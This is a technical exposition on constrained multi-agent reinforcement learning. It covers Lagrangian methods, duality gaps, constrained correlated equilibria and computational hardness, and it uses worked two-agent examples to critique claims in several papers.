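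$$P(b)=\max\big\{\,3,\ 3-2\sqrt b+3b\,\big\}\qquad\text{for } 0\le b\le1 .$$

With one agent, $P$ is concave, and the slope of its tangent at $b$ is the right multiplier. In the example, $P$ stays at 3 until $b=4/9$ and then bends upward to 4 at $b=1$. Of the lines that never go below $P$, the lowest at $b=\tfrac12$ runs from 3 at $b=0$ to 4 at $b=1$. Its height at $b=\tfrac12$ is 3.5, well above $P$.

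Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give the same explanation for games with many states. A constraint on joint behaviour couples the agents' policies, and the set of joint occupancy measures does not obviously split into one convex problem per agent.

The duality gap can be small even when a solution of the dual problem far exceeds the cost bound. If the bound is 0.01 instead of 1/2, the best feasible reward is 3 and the dual value is 3.01, so the gap is only 0.01. But the optimal multiplier is still 1, and "both 2", whose cost is a hundred times the bound, is still a solution of the dual problem at that multiplier.

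Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that the Slater condition guarantees strong duality. Their theorem covers potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly an agent's gain whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The two-agent example is such a game because the shared reward is a potential function. It meets the theorem's assumptions with a slack of 1/2 but has a duality gap, so the theorem is false as stated.

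The proof wrongly assumes that the distributions over states and actions that policies can produce form a convex set. Feng and colleagues adapt the proof from Chen and colleagues, who let agents correlate their actions. The set is convex in that setting, but not when agents act independently. The dual problem printed in Feng and colleagues' paper also maximises only over policies that already meet the constraint. That version would have no duality gap, since $\lambda=0$ solves it, but its inner problem would be as hard as the original one. Their algorithm instead solves the dual without this restriction on policies.

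Their algorithm repeatedly solves the game for the current multiplier, updates the multiplier, and finally outputs one of the policies at random. The paper claims that the expected excess of the output policy's cost over the bound becomes close to zero. In the two-agent example, however, a solver that always finds the best policy for the current multiplier ends up playing "both 2" half the time, so the expected excess tends to 1/4. The proof derives an inequality for a comparison multiplier that is fixed across rounds, but then picks a different one for each round. With a fixed comparison multiplier, the argument only bounds an average in which rounds with cost below the bound offset rounds with cost above it.

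Feng and colleagues also propose a test for slack that doesn't depend on the duality claim. For each agent, the test treats all the others as a single opponent who wants to maximise the cost, and solves the resulting two-sided game. If the agent can still keep the cost strictly below the bound, it has slack. With three or more agents, the test can miss slack that exists, because the combined opponent can coordinate. For example, the ambulance with two roads would fail the test, even though it always has a safe response when the other vehicles act independently.

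### What the learners do

Suppose the agents find the exact best joint policy for each value of the multiplier, the multiplier starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. They play "both 2" for the first 20 rounds, and the multiplier rises by 0.05 a round until it reaches 1. From then on they alternate between "both 1" and "both 2". The average reward tends to 3.5 and the average cost to 1/2. But in every second round the cost is 1, twice the bound, and the agents never play the best feasible policy or anything close to it.

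Fixing the multiplier at the right value to avoid the alternation does not make the best feasible policy a maximum of the penalized reward. At $\lambda=3-\sqrt2\approx1.586$, that policy, $p=q\approx0.707$, is an equilibrium of the penalized game but only a saddle point. The penalized reward there is 3.086, against 3.793 for "both 1" and 3.207 for "both 2". Neither agent can reach either of these corners alone, so neither can gain by deviating alone, but both gain if they move in the same direction.

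Gradient learners change their own probabilities slightly in whichever direction raises their priced reward, so errors grow when both agents start too high or both start too low. If both start 0.01 too high, the slope of agent 1's priced reward is $-1+\sqrt2\,q$, which is slightly positive, so agent 1 raises $p$. This makes agent 2's slope steeper, and agent 2's increase in $q$ does the same to agent 1's. With a step size of 0.1, the error grows by about 14% per step, and both agents reach $p=q=1$ after 26 steps. If both start 0.01 too low, they reach zero after 33 steps. Only equal and opposite errors correct themselves.

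Adjusting the price at the same time does not stabilise the point. Let $x$ be the small error that both agents share, $y$ the error in the price, and $\kappa$ the speed at which the price reacts. Near the equilibrium,

$$\dot x=\sqrt2\,x-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,y,\qquad \dot y=\sqrt2\,\kappa\,x .$$

The two growth rates of this system sum to $\sqrt2$ for every $\kappa$, so at least one has a positive real part, and almost any small error grows.

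Suppose the price moves much more slowly than the policies, and gradient learners start at "both 2". This remains an equilibrium of the priced game until the price exceeds 2, because an agent who switches alone earns only 2. With the same steps of 0.05, the learners stay there for about 40 rounds at twice the permitted cost. Then they switch to "both 1" and never leave, because "both 1" is an equilibrium at every price, including zero. Their final policy is safe, with a reward of 3, but this is due to a lucky feature of the game, not to duality.

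The failure arises because the penalty is proportional to the expected cost. Adding a quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(pq-\tfrac12)^2$ with $\rho>\sqrt2$ makes the best feasible policy a local maximum of the penalised reward, and nearby gradient learners return to it. But the square of an expected cost is not a sum of penalties on individual actions, so the penalised problem is no longer an ordinary Markov game, and the agents need to know the current expected cost to compute their own gradients.

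### Averages of independent policies

If a single agent's policy oscillates, the agent can average its occupancy measures and convert the average into one policy. Alatur and colleagues use this step in their algorithm whenever one agent solves its CMDP while the others keep their policies fixed.

With several agents, the same calculation produces a joint policy that may need a common signal. The average of "both 1" and "both 2" is the coin flip again. Without a shared coin, each agent can only average its own behaviour, so it chooses each action half the time. The agents then earn 2.75 at an expected cost of 1/4, which satisfies the constraint but earns less than always playing action 1.

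Averaging can also violate the constraint, even when every policy in the sequence satisfies it. Suppose the two agents take turns entering a junction (action 2) while the other waits (action 1), so they never collide. If each agent averages its own behaviour, it enters half the time regardless of what the other does, and they collide in a quarter of all rounds.

Each agent chooses each action half the time in both cases, so the individual averages are identical, and no rule based only on those averages can recover the right joint behaviour. A shared random draw would work, with all agents replaying their policies from the same past round. The averages then hold in expectation over the draw, but the agents may draw a round with "both 2".

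### A collision on a grid

Alatur and colleagues also ran a test with more than one state. Two agents start in the bottom left cell of a 4×4 grid and have six moves to collect the rewards on the cells. The largest reward is 10, at a target cell. At each step, an agent can go up, down, left or right, and the move always succeeds unless it would take the agent off the grid. The agents maximise the sum of their rewards. They incur a cost of 1 whenever they occupy the same cell, except at the start and the target, and the expected cost may be at most 0.1.

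When the agents take turns solving their own CMDPs (coordinate ascent, covered in a later section), they start from a policy with no collisions and settle on one with a single collision in about 10% of episodes. This reaches the bound without exceeding it. Under one solution of the dual problem, they collide once in every episode, ten times the permitted rate. The test is small and the agents know how the grid works, so errors in learning the environment can't explain the collisions. But the test shows only one of the possible dual solutions, and a solver might happen to return a safer one.

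Strong duality would not remove this problem. Alatur and colleagues change the two-agent example so that the agents earn 3 instead of 2 when they choose different actions. The reward becomes $3+pq$, and the best feasible value and the dual value are both 3.5. At the optimal multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian equals 3.5 for every joint policy, so every joint policy solves the dual problem. One such policy has both agents always choosing action 2, which violates the bound. Another is $p=q=\tfrac12$, which meets the bound but is not an equilibrium, since either agent can raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always choosing action 2.

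A single agent faces the same ambiguity at the right multiplier, but it can reach the solution by averaging, which independent agents in general cannot do. Some games have enough structure for the Lagrangian approach to work. For example, *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a Lagrangian method with regret guarantees for two opposed agents who each control their own state.

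### Treating the sequence as the solution

The main response to these failures is to look for a sequence of policies rather than a single one. Alternating between "both 1" and "both 2" can count as an equilibrium if it meets the bound on average and no agent has an incentive to deviate. This equilibrium is nonstationary because the agents' behaviour depends on the round as well as the state.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* develops this idea for agents with their own constraints, which may depend on everyone's actions. It extends earlier work on constraints that all agents share. In each round, the agents

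1. solve the priced game for the current multipliers, without any constraints;
2. simulate trajectories under the resulting policies to estimate their rewards and costs;
3. raise their multipliers if the cost was above the bound and lower them if it was below.

A shared constraint has one multiplier, but when agents have their own constraints, each agent keeps its own multipliers and updates them from what it observes locally. The paper's main result is that the sequence of policies converges to a feasible, nonstationary Nash equilibrium of the constrained game.

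A short calculation explains why such a result is possible despite the duality gap. Take one shared constraint, a multiplier that starts at 0, and an exact equilibrium $\pi_k$ of the priced game in every round. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\eta\,(V_c(\pi_k)-b)$, so after $K$ rounds

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}V_c(\pi_k)\ \le\ b+\frac{\lambda_K}{\eta K}.$$

The Slater condition cannot close the duality gap, but it keeps the multiplier bounded, so the average cost approaches the bound or falls below it. Suppose every agent has a fallback policy that keeps the cost at or below $b-\xi$ whatever the others do, and no change of policy can alter its expected reward by more than $R$. At an equilibrium $\pi_k$ of the game with penalty $\lambda_k$, no agent gains by switching to its fallback, so $\lambda_k\,(V_c(\pi_k)-b+\xi)\le R$. If $\lambda_k$ exceeds $R/\xi$, the cost is therefore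 below the bound and the multiplier decreases.

Next, let agent $i$ deviate to policies $\sigma_k$, which may differ from round to round. In every round, the gain is at most the extra cost times the price. Adding up the rounds and using the update rule once more gives

$$\text{average gain}\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,G^2}{2}+\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda_k\big(V_c(\sigma_k,\pi_{-i,k})-b\big),$$

where $G$ is the largest possible distance between the cost and the bound. If the deviation meets the bound in every round, the last term is zero or negative, and the agent gains at most $\eta G^2/2$. In the two-agent example with $\eta=0.1$, this is 0.0125.

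A deviation that meets the bound only on average is harder to rule out. An agent might stay under the bound in rounds when the multiplier is low and exceed it in rounds when the multiplier is high, which would make the last term positive. This matters little if the multiplier settles into a narrow band, as it does in the alternation. If the multiplier keeps varying widely, the calculation does not rule out a profitable deviation of this kind.

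In the two-agent example, neither agent gains by leaving the alternation, even if all deviations are allowed, because "both 1" and "both 2" are each equilibria of the game without constraints. The average reward of 3.5 beats the best that independent stationary policies can achieve. The agents can coordinate without a coin because both know whether the round is odd or even. The duality gap disappears if the game lasts two steps, the total expected cost must be at most 1, and policies may depend on the step. The agents then play "both 1" first and "both 2" second, and earn 7, twice the dual value of the one-step game.

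### Games where the method settles down, and games where it can't work

In the game of the driver and the traffic warden, with a bound of 0.1 expected tickets, the method finds the stationary equilibrium. Only the driver has a multiplier, $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is below 1, the driver always uses the bus lane and the warden always inspects. Above 1, the penalized game has a single equilibrium, in which the driver uses the lane half the time and the warden inspects with probability $1/\lambda$. The expected number of tickets is then $1/(2\lambda)$, so the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches 5, where the warden inspects 20% of the time and the two players are at the constrained equilibrium.

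However, the driver gets this information by exceeding the ticket bound in every round on the way to the equilibrium. The total excess approaches the final multiplier divided by the step size, which is 50 tickets when $\eta=0.1$. A larger step size reduces this total, but in the two-agent example it would widen the band in which the multiplier moves.

The method fails for the two cyclists who each need the other's lamp to be bright. Each cyclist's multiplier penalizes the dimness of the other's lamp, which that cyclist does not control. However large the penalty, both do best with their own lamps off, so the multipliers grow forever and the lamps stay off. A convergence theorem for own constraints has to exclude this game, and the Slater condition does so.

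The most demanding assumption is that the priced game can be solved in the first step of each round. The priced game is an ordinary Markov game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is hard in general. With a shared constraint and a single price, Alatur and colleagues prove that a potential game remains a potential game after pricing, so existing algorithms apply. Pricing usually doesn't preserve this property if the agents have different multipliers. In the two-agent example, agent 1's gain from choosing action 2 grows by $3-\lambda_1$ when agent 2 switches from action 1 to action 2, and agent 2's gain grows by $3-\lambda_2$ when the roles are reversed. A potential function exists only if these two amounts are equal. When each agent has its own constraint, the solver therefore usually has to handle games that are not potential games.

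The solver's choice among several equilibria matters too. For prices between 0 and 2, "both 1" and "both 2" are equilibria of the priced game. A solver could return "both 2" until the price reaches 2, then "both 1" until the price falls back to 0, and repeat. With $\eta=0.1$, the agents would spend 40 rounds at twice the permitted cost, then 40 rounds at zero cost. The long-run average cost would be the same as under strict alternation.

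### When safety on average is enough

Suppose a round is a single play of the game, and the cost is a collision. Agents who play the stationary policy $p=q\approx0.707$ collide at random in about half of all plays, while agents who alternate collide in every second play. Over a hundred plays, both pairs have about fifty collisions, but the alternating agents earn more. Someone who accepts a bound on expected collisions has little reason to prefer the stationary policy, as long as the same people bear the risk throughout.

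The comparison changes if the agents keep each policy for a long time. A fleet of vehicles might drive on one policy for a month before the multiplier is updated. In half the months, every encounter would then end in a collision, and the people on the road in those months would not benefit from the safe ones. For them, the relevant measure is the strong violation, in which rounds below the bound do not offset rounds above it.

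Meeting a limit on average over time is enough for costs that accumulate and offset one another, such as yearly emissions, wear on a machine or power use. A transmitter that exceeds its power limit in one minute and stays equally far below it in the next has the same electricity bill as one that uses exactly the limit in both. Meeting the limit on average is not enough when a single bad period does lasting damage. A factory that releases twice the safe concentration of a poison into a river every other week will kill the fish, even if the average concentration is within the limit.

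The agents must also keep playing the sequence. Violations during training in a simulator harm nobody, but an engineer who deploys the final policy may get "both 2" permanently. Deploying the whole sequence requires a common clock. If one of the two agents in the example falls a round behind, they always choose differently and earn 2, though they incur no constraint cost. If one car falls a round behind at the junction where the cars take turns, both enter together in every second round.

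## Correlated equilibria and the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria

Using Lagrange multipliers turns a constrained game into a series of unconstrained ones, but each of these still has to be solved. If solving them means finding a Nash equilibrium, no known algorithm is fast in every game, even with one state, two agents and no constraints.

### An end that must exist but is hard to find

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The main evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for computing Nash equilibria comes from a class of problems called PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

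The standard problem in this class resembles a maze of one-way corridors. Every room has at most one way in and one way out, and the entrance room has only a way out. Someone who walks from the entrance can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need another way in. Since there are finitely many rooms, the walk must reach a dead end. The task is to find a dead end, given a short program that computes the neighbours of any room. Thirty binary digits are enough to number a billion rooms, so walking the whole path can take far too long.

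An approximate Nash equilibrium also always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete. The problem is in the class PPAD, and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it, so an efficient algorithm for Nash equilibria would solve them all. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni et al., 2025) cites results from cryptography that make such an algorithm unlikely. It is a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, though some papers state it as fact.

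An ordinary Markov game is a constrained game whose bounds are too loose to matter, so constrained Nash equilibria are at least as hard to find as ordinary ones. They are easier to find in some games where the agents have opposed interests or where there is a potential function. For other games, researchers have looked for a weaker kind of equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium.

### A mediator who recommends actions

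In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a joint action from a probability distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light acts like such a mediator when it shows green to one road and red to the other.

In a one-shot game, let $z(a)$ be the probability of the joint action $a$. The condition is

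$$\sum_{a_{-i}} z(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

for every agent $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$. These inequalities are linear in $z$, so a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium also requires $z$ to be a product of independent policies. The unknown probabilities then multiply one another, and the problem is no longer linear.

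### Which deviations a constraint permits

Chen, Ma and Zhou, in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, extend the definition to constrained games with episodes of $H$ steps. The mediator's joint policy $\pi$ recommends actions at every step and may depend on the whole history. An agent deviates through a modification $\phi$, which gives the probabilities of the actions it will actually take after each history and recommendation. Write $\phi\circ\pi$ for the resulting behaviour when the other agents obey. A constrained correlated equilibrium is a feasible $\pi$ with

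$$V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ V_i(\phi\circ\pi)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \phi \text{ such that } \phi\circ\pi \text{ is feasible}.$$

In the two-agent example, suppose the mediator recommends "both 1" or "both 2" with probability 1/2 each. This earns 3.5 and has an expected cost of 1/2, which the bound just allows. Let agent 1 choose action 2 with probability $x$ when told action 1 and with probability $y$ when told action 2. Its expected reward is

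$$\tfrac12(3-x)+\tfrac12(2+2y)\;=\;2.5-\tfrac{x}{2}+y,$$

and the expected cost is $y/2$. The cost never exceeds 1/2, so the definition permits every modification. The reward is largest at $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is obedience. The same holds for agent 2, so the lottery is a constrained correlated equilibrium. No feasible lottery earns more.

The bound matters more in another lottery, which mixes the constrained Nash equilibria $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$. The mediator tosses a coin to choose between them, draws the actions from the chosen equilibrium, and tells each agent only its own action. The probability that both agents choose action 2 is 1/2, and each agent is the only one to choose it with probability 1/4. The expected reward is 3 and the expected cost is 1/2.

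When agent 1 is told to choose action 1, it knows that agent 2 has been told to choose action 2. Agent 1 would like to choose action 2 as well, but doing so every time would raise the expected cost to 3/4. It can offset this increase by choosing action 1 half the time when it is told to choose action 2. The expected cost then stays at 1/2 and the reward rises to 3.125, so the lottery is not an equilibrium.

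Without constraints, an agent can decide separately for each recommendation whether to obey. A bound on total cost links these decisions, because a lower cost after one recommendation leaves room for a higher cost after another. The bound also means that a test for equilibrium must consider randomised deviations. Agent 1 has three deterministic alternatives to obedience. Always choosing action 2 breaks the bound, while always choosing action 1 earns 2.25 and doing the opposite of every recommendation earns 2.75, both less than the 3 it earns by obeying. Chen and colleagues prove that checking deterministic deviations is enough to test for an equilibrium when there are no constraints, but not when there are.

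Their paper is inconsistent about whose bounds a deviation must satisfy. The definition requires it to satisfy every agent's bounds, but the optimisation problem behind their algorithm imposes only the deviating agent's own. These requirements are the same for a shared constraint, but differ if only agent 2 is subject to the bound. At the middle of the curve, agent 1 can then raise the reward by always choosing action 2, which puts agent 2 over its bound. The optimisation problem allows this deviation although the definition forbids it, so the two are not equivalent for own constraints, as the paper claims they are. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Phi-Equilibria*, also required deviations to satisfy everyone's bounds at first, but later corrected this to the deviating agent's own.

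They also show that every constrained Nash equilibrium is a constrained correlated equilibrium. If the mediator draws the recommendations independently, an agent learns nothing about the others' recommendations from its own, so a modification can only change how often the agent plays each of its actions. Constrained correlated equilibria therefore exist whenever constrained Nash equilibria do. For general state spaces, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove existence only for the weak version, in which agents must decide whether to obey before they hear a recommendation.

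### Why the Lagrangian has no gap

For a fixed joint policy $\pi$, agent $i$ looks for its best permitted modification. With one constraint, the Lagrangian of this problem is

$$L_i(\phi,\lambda_i)=V_i(\phi\circ\pi)-\lambda_i\big(V_{c_i}(\phi\circ\pi)-b_i\big).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that there is no duality gap if, for every joint policy, each agent has a modification that keeps it below its bounds by a fixed margin $\xi$. In the lottery over the two ends of the curve, for example, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a dual value of 3.125, which equals the reward agent 1 gets from its best permitted modification.

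The proof resembles the one for a single agent but uses probabilities of whole episodes instead of occupancy measures. Expected rewards and costs are linear in these probabilities. For any two modifications, a third produces the average of their distributions over episodes. After each history, it follows the two original modifications in proportion to how likely each was to produce that history. The set of distributions that one agent can bring about is therefore convex. Chen and colleagues also show that it is compact, and strong duality follows.

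The theorem concerns one agent's deviation while everyone else obeys. The gap of 0.414 for product policies arises in a different problem, where all agents choose their policies together. Each agent's deviation problem is a CMDP, so it has no gap even if the others randomise independently. Correlation helps by making the priced game easier to solve and by letting the agents use a mixture of joint policies.

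### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues sets every multiplier to 0 and chooses a step size $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In each round $t$, it does the following:

1. It gives every agent the priced reward $r_i-\lambda_i c_i$ and ignores the bounds.
2. It uses a subroutine to find a joint policy $\pi_t$ from which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ in this unconstrained game.
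3. It raises $\lambda_i$ by $\eta\,(V_{c_i}(\pi_t)-b_i)$, or lowers it if this is negative, and keeps the result between 0 and $2HR/\xi$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step.

After $T$ rounds, it draws one round at random and returns that round's policy. The expected gain from the best permitted deviation is at most

$$\frac{2(HC)^2}{\sqrt T}+\epsilon,$$

where $C$ measures the largest cost per step. In the two-agent example, $H=C=1$, so with an exact subroutine this bound falls to 0.01 after 40,000 rounds.

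The paper claims a similar rate, of order $1/\sqrt T+\epsilon$, for the expected constraint violation of the policy drawn. This violation counts only amounts above the bound, so rounds below the bound cannot offset it. The two-agent example contradicts the claim. Suppose the subroutine always returns the joint policy with the highest priced reward, and $T=10{,}000$. The algorithm plays "both 2" for the first 200 rounds and then alternates between "both 2" and "both 1", so it draws "both 2" with probability 0.51. The expected cost is 0.51, close to the bound of 0.5. But the expected violation is $0.51\times0.5\approx0.26$, while the theorem's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.04. More rounds bring the expected cost closer to the bound, but the expected violation stays near 1/4.

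What the algorithm delivers is therefore a mixture that meets the bound on average, and the agents need shared randomness to play it.

For the subroutine, Chen and colleagues use V-learning, a decentralised method that stores an estimated value for each state instead of each joint action. It needs on the order of $H^5SA^2\epsilon^{-2}$ samples per round, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. The number of rounds grows like $H^4\epsilon^{-2}$, for a total of $H^9SA^2\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. Unlike the number of joint actions, this total doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it is still enormous. For ten steps, ten states, four actions per agent and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives $1.6\times10^{15}$ samples before constants, and the constants grow as the slack $\xi$ shrinks.

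### How constraints bring the difficulty back

Chen and colleagues introduced their equilibrium as one that agents can compute in polynomial time. Bernasconi and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is unlikely, because finding any approximate constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even in one-shot games and even if agents must decide whether to obey a recommendation before they hear it.

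The simplest form of their argument uses two agents with opposite rewards, and cost bounds that force agent 1 to use every action as often as agent 2 does. Let $h$ be these common frequencies and $z$ the mediator's lottery. If agent 1 ignores the mediator, it must still use the frequencies $h$. Agent 2 has no constraint and may switch to any frequencies $y$. Let $B(x,y)$ be agent 2's expected reward when the agents independently use frequencies $x$ and $y$. If neither agent gains by ignoring the mediator, then

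$$r_1(z)\ge -B(h,h),\qquad r_2(z)\ge B(h,y)\ \text{ for every } y .$$

The rewards $r_1(z)$ and $r_2(z)$ sum to zero, so adding the inequalities gives $B(h,h)\ge B(h,y)$. This condition doesn't depend on the lottery, and it means that $h$ is agent 2's best response to $h$. A suitable choice of $B$ makes it the condition for a Nash equilibrium of any other two-agent game, so with the constraints, correlated equilibria are no longer easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

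This does not contradict the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, because the algorithm does not return a single policy that passes both tests. In each round, no agent can gain by a permitted deviation from the policy, up to an error that is small on average, but the policy may break the bound. The average of the policies over all rounds approximately meets the bound, but agents may gain by deviating from this average. For example, the coin toss between $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ averages two equilibria but is not itself an equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, with an example in which an agent gains 1/3 by deviating from the average. If the claimed violation rate were correct, the policy in at least one round would pass both tests. Checking every round would find that policy and so solve a PPAD-complete problem efficiently.

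In ordinary one-shot games, the correlated equilibria form a convex set, so a linear program can also find the best one, such as the one with the highest total reward. Under constraints, the set may not be convex. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an approximate equilibrium whose total reward is within any fixed factor of the best. NP-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness.

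Some constrained one-shot games remain easy. With a fixed number of agents and constraints, the 2023 paper gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\xi$. For fixed multipliers, the requirement

$$r_i(z)\ \ge\ \max_\phi\big[r_i(\phi\circ z)-\lambda_i\,(c_i(\phi\circ z)-b_i)\big]-\epsilon$$

amounts to linear inequalities in $z$. Because the deviation problem has no duality gap, every equilibrium meets this requirement for some multipliers. The algorithm tries a grid of multipliers and solves a linear program for each. The grid grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but the two-agent example has only one. The hardness proof, by contrast, needs two constraints per action for agent 1, or many agents.

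The problem is also easy when each agent's costs depend only on its own actions, as with a limit on transmission power, and agents decide whether to follow the recommendation before they hear it. The permitted deviations then no longer depend on the lottery, so the set of equilibria is convex again. Agents can also learn an approximate equilibrium without central control, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

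Difficulty can arise even without shared bounds. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves PPAD-completeness for games in which each agent chooses a point in a polytope instead of an action from a list. Linear programming still finds correlated equilibria in ordinary matrix games.

### Stationary recommendations and the 2015 algorithm

Before Chen and colleagues' work, *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hakami and Dehghan, 2015) studied discounted games in which a trusted referee recommends actions based only on the current state. If the other agents obey, each agent faces a CMDP whose state includes the recommendation and the others' previous actions.

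Hakami and Dehghan's algorithm runs three updates at different speeds. The fastest moves each agent away from its current action with probability proportional to its regret at not having used another. A slower one estimates the long-run value of actions, and the slowest adjusts the multipliers. Agents observe one another's actions but keep their value estimates private. Hakami and Dehghan prove that play converges to the set of stationary correlated equilibria, but they give no convergence rate. They test the algorithm on a wireless network.

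Chen and colleagues object that this equilibrium of the priced game need not be an equilibrium of the constrained game. Bernasconi and colleagues add that the definition covers only deterministic deviations. Under this definition, an agent would accept the coin toss between the two ends of the curve, although a randomised deviation would earn it 0.125 more.

A general convergence rate polynomial in all the relevant quantities is also unlikely. Daskalakis et al. (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, show that even stationary coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents decide whether to follow a recommendation before they hear it, are intractable to compute. This holds even without constraints, for two agents who take turns, and for a fixed discount factor and accuracy. As *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) notes, Daskalakis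 et al. avoid the problem by learning nonstationary equilibria. Chen and colleagues' policies are also nonstationary, since they may depend on the step and the whole history.

### Doing without a mediator

Feng and colleagues (AAAI 2025) apply the same primal-dual method to constrained Nash equilibria, without a mediator, in discounted potential games with one shared constraint. They assume bounded rewards and costs and the Slater condition for games. The subroutine finds an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the priced game.

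The expected gain from a permitted deviation and the constraint violation are both bounded by terms of order $\epsilon+1/\sqrt T$. With a subroutine that needs $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, the total number of samples is of order $\epsilon^{-5}$, while the known lower bound is $\epsilon^{-2}$. A variant that is more likely to return a later round improves the $1/\sqrt T$ in the bound on gains to $1/(\sqrt T\log T)$. Reducing the step size by a factor of $\log T$ gives the same improvement without reweighting the rounds.

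The bound on gains still holds because it does not depend on the false duality theorem, but the bound on violations fails in the two-agent example. Only the mixture of rounds meets the cost bound on average, and the agents need a common signal to play it, even without a mediator.

### Who sends the signal, and what one recommendation costs

The lottery over "both 1" and "both 2" needs only a public coin flip. A company could give all its vehicles the same random seed, while cars from several manufacturers would need a common standard. Other lotteries need a trusted mediator, because the agents follow their instructions only while each is unsure what the others have been told. Someone must also choose the lottery, which normally requires knowing every agent's rewards.

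With the public coin, as with strict alternation, the agents obey without enforcement. The mediator is a greater risk, because if it always recommended "both 2", both agents would earn 4 and still have no reason to disobey, but the expected cost would be twice the bound. It may be better to enforce the bound on the mediator's lottery, since a regulator can inspect one lottery more easily than the private probabilities of many agents. Agents do not obey every constrained correlated equilibrium without enforcement. If the mediator draws recommendations from the middle of the curve, each agent gains by breaking the bound, as it does without a mediator.

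The bound also does little to limit the expected cost after any one recommendation. When the public coin selects action 2, each agent knows that the other has received the same recommendation, so the cost is certain to be 1 if both obey. If that cost represents a collision, the mediator is recommending actions that make both drivers crash, which the bound allows because the mediator does this only half the time.

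Suppose instead that each agent refuses any recommendation whose expected cost, given what the agent has been told, is above 1/2. An agent told to choose action 2 must then think the other is at least as likely to have been told action 1 as action 2. The lottery must therefore give each of the two outcomes in which only one agent chooses action 2 at least as much probability as "both 2". "Both 2" earns 4 and the other two outcomes earn 2 each, so together the three average at most about 2.67. "Both 1" earns 3, so the mediator does best by always recommending it.

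## Agents with separate dynamics, and two opposed agents

In many systems, the agents do not move one another's state. A building's battery charges and drains according to what that building does, and a phone's antenna points where that phone turns it, although the buildings share a power line and the phones disturb each other's signals. In such a game each agent $i$ has its own state $s_i$, and the transition probabilities factor:

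$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i p_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i).$$

If each agent also acts only on what it knows about its own state, its occupancy measure $x_i(s_i,a_i)$ depends only on its own policy. The bookkeeping equations for $x_i$ contain only $p_i$, so agent $i$ chooses $x_i$ from the same convex set whatever the others do. In a general Markov game, this set changes with the others' policies.

### Costs that add and costs that multiply

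Suppose two radios run on one generator. In each period a radio decides whether to wake up and, once awake, whether to transmit, which takes one unit of power. Let $u_i$ be the share of periods in which radio $i$ transmits. This is one entry of its occupancy measure. If the generator can supply one unit per period on average, the constraint is $u_1+u_2\le1$. In general, a cost that adds up over agents gives

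$$V_c=\sum_i\sum_{s_i,a_i}c_i(s_i,a_i)\,x_i(s_i,a_i)\ \le\ b,$$

which is linear in all the occupancy measures together. The average of two feasible joint choices is then always feasible. For example, the radios may use $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and they may also use the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

Now suppose that power is plentiful, but the radios jam each other when both transmit, and this may happen in at most 10% of periods. If they transmit independently, the constraint is $u_1u_2\le0.1$. In general, a cost that depends on the combination of actions gives

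$$V_c=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\prod_i x_i(s_i,a_i)\ \le\ b .$$

This constraint, like $pq\le\tfrac12$ in the two-agent example, defines a nonconvex set, so collision constraints can be nonconvex even when the agents have separate dynamics.

The product formula can also fail. Independent agents have independent states at any one time, but the average of a product over time is not always the product of the averages. Two traffic lights that change colour at every step and both start on red always agree, while the formula gives agreement half the time. For long-run averages, the formula is correct if each agent's chain settles into a steady state instead of cycling. For discounted sums, it can fail even then. If two agents both start in state A and leave it for good after one step, they are both in A for a discounted fraction $1-\gamma$ of the time, but the formula gives $(1-\gamma)^2$. Additive costs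 avoid this problem because they depend only on each agent's own averages.

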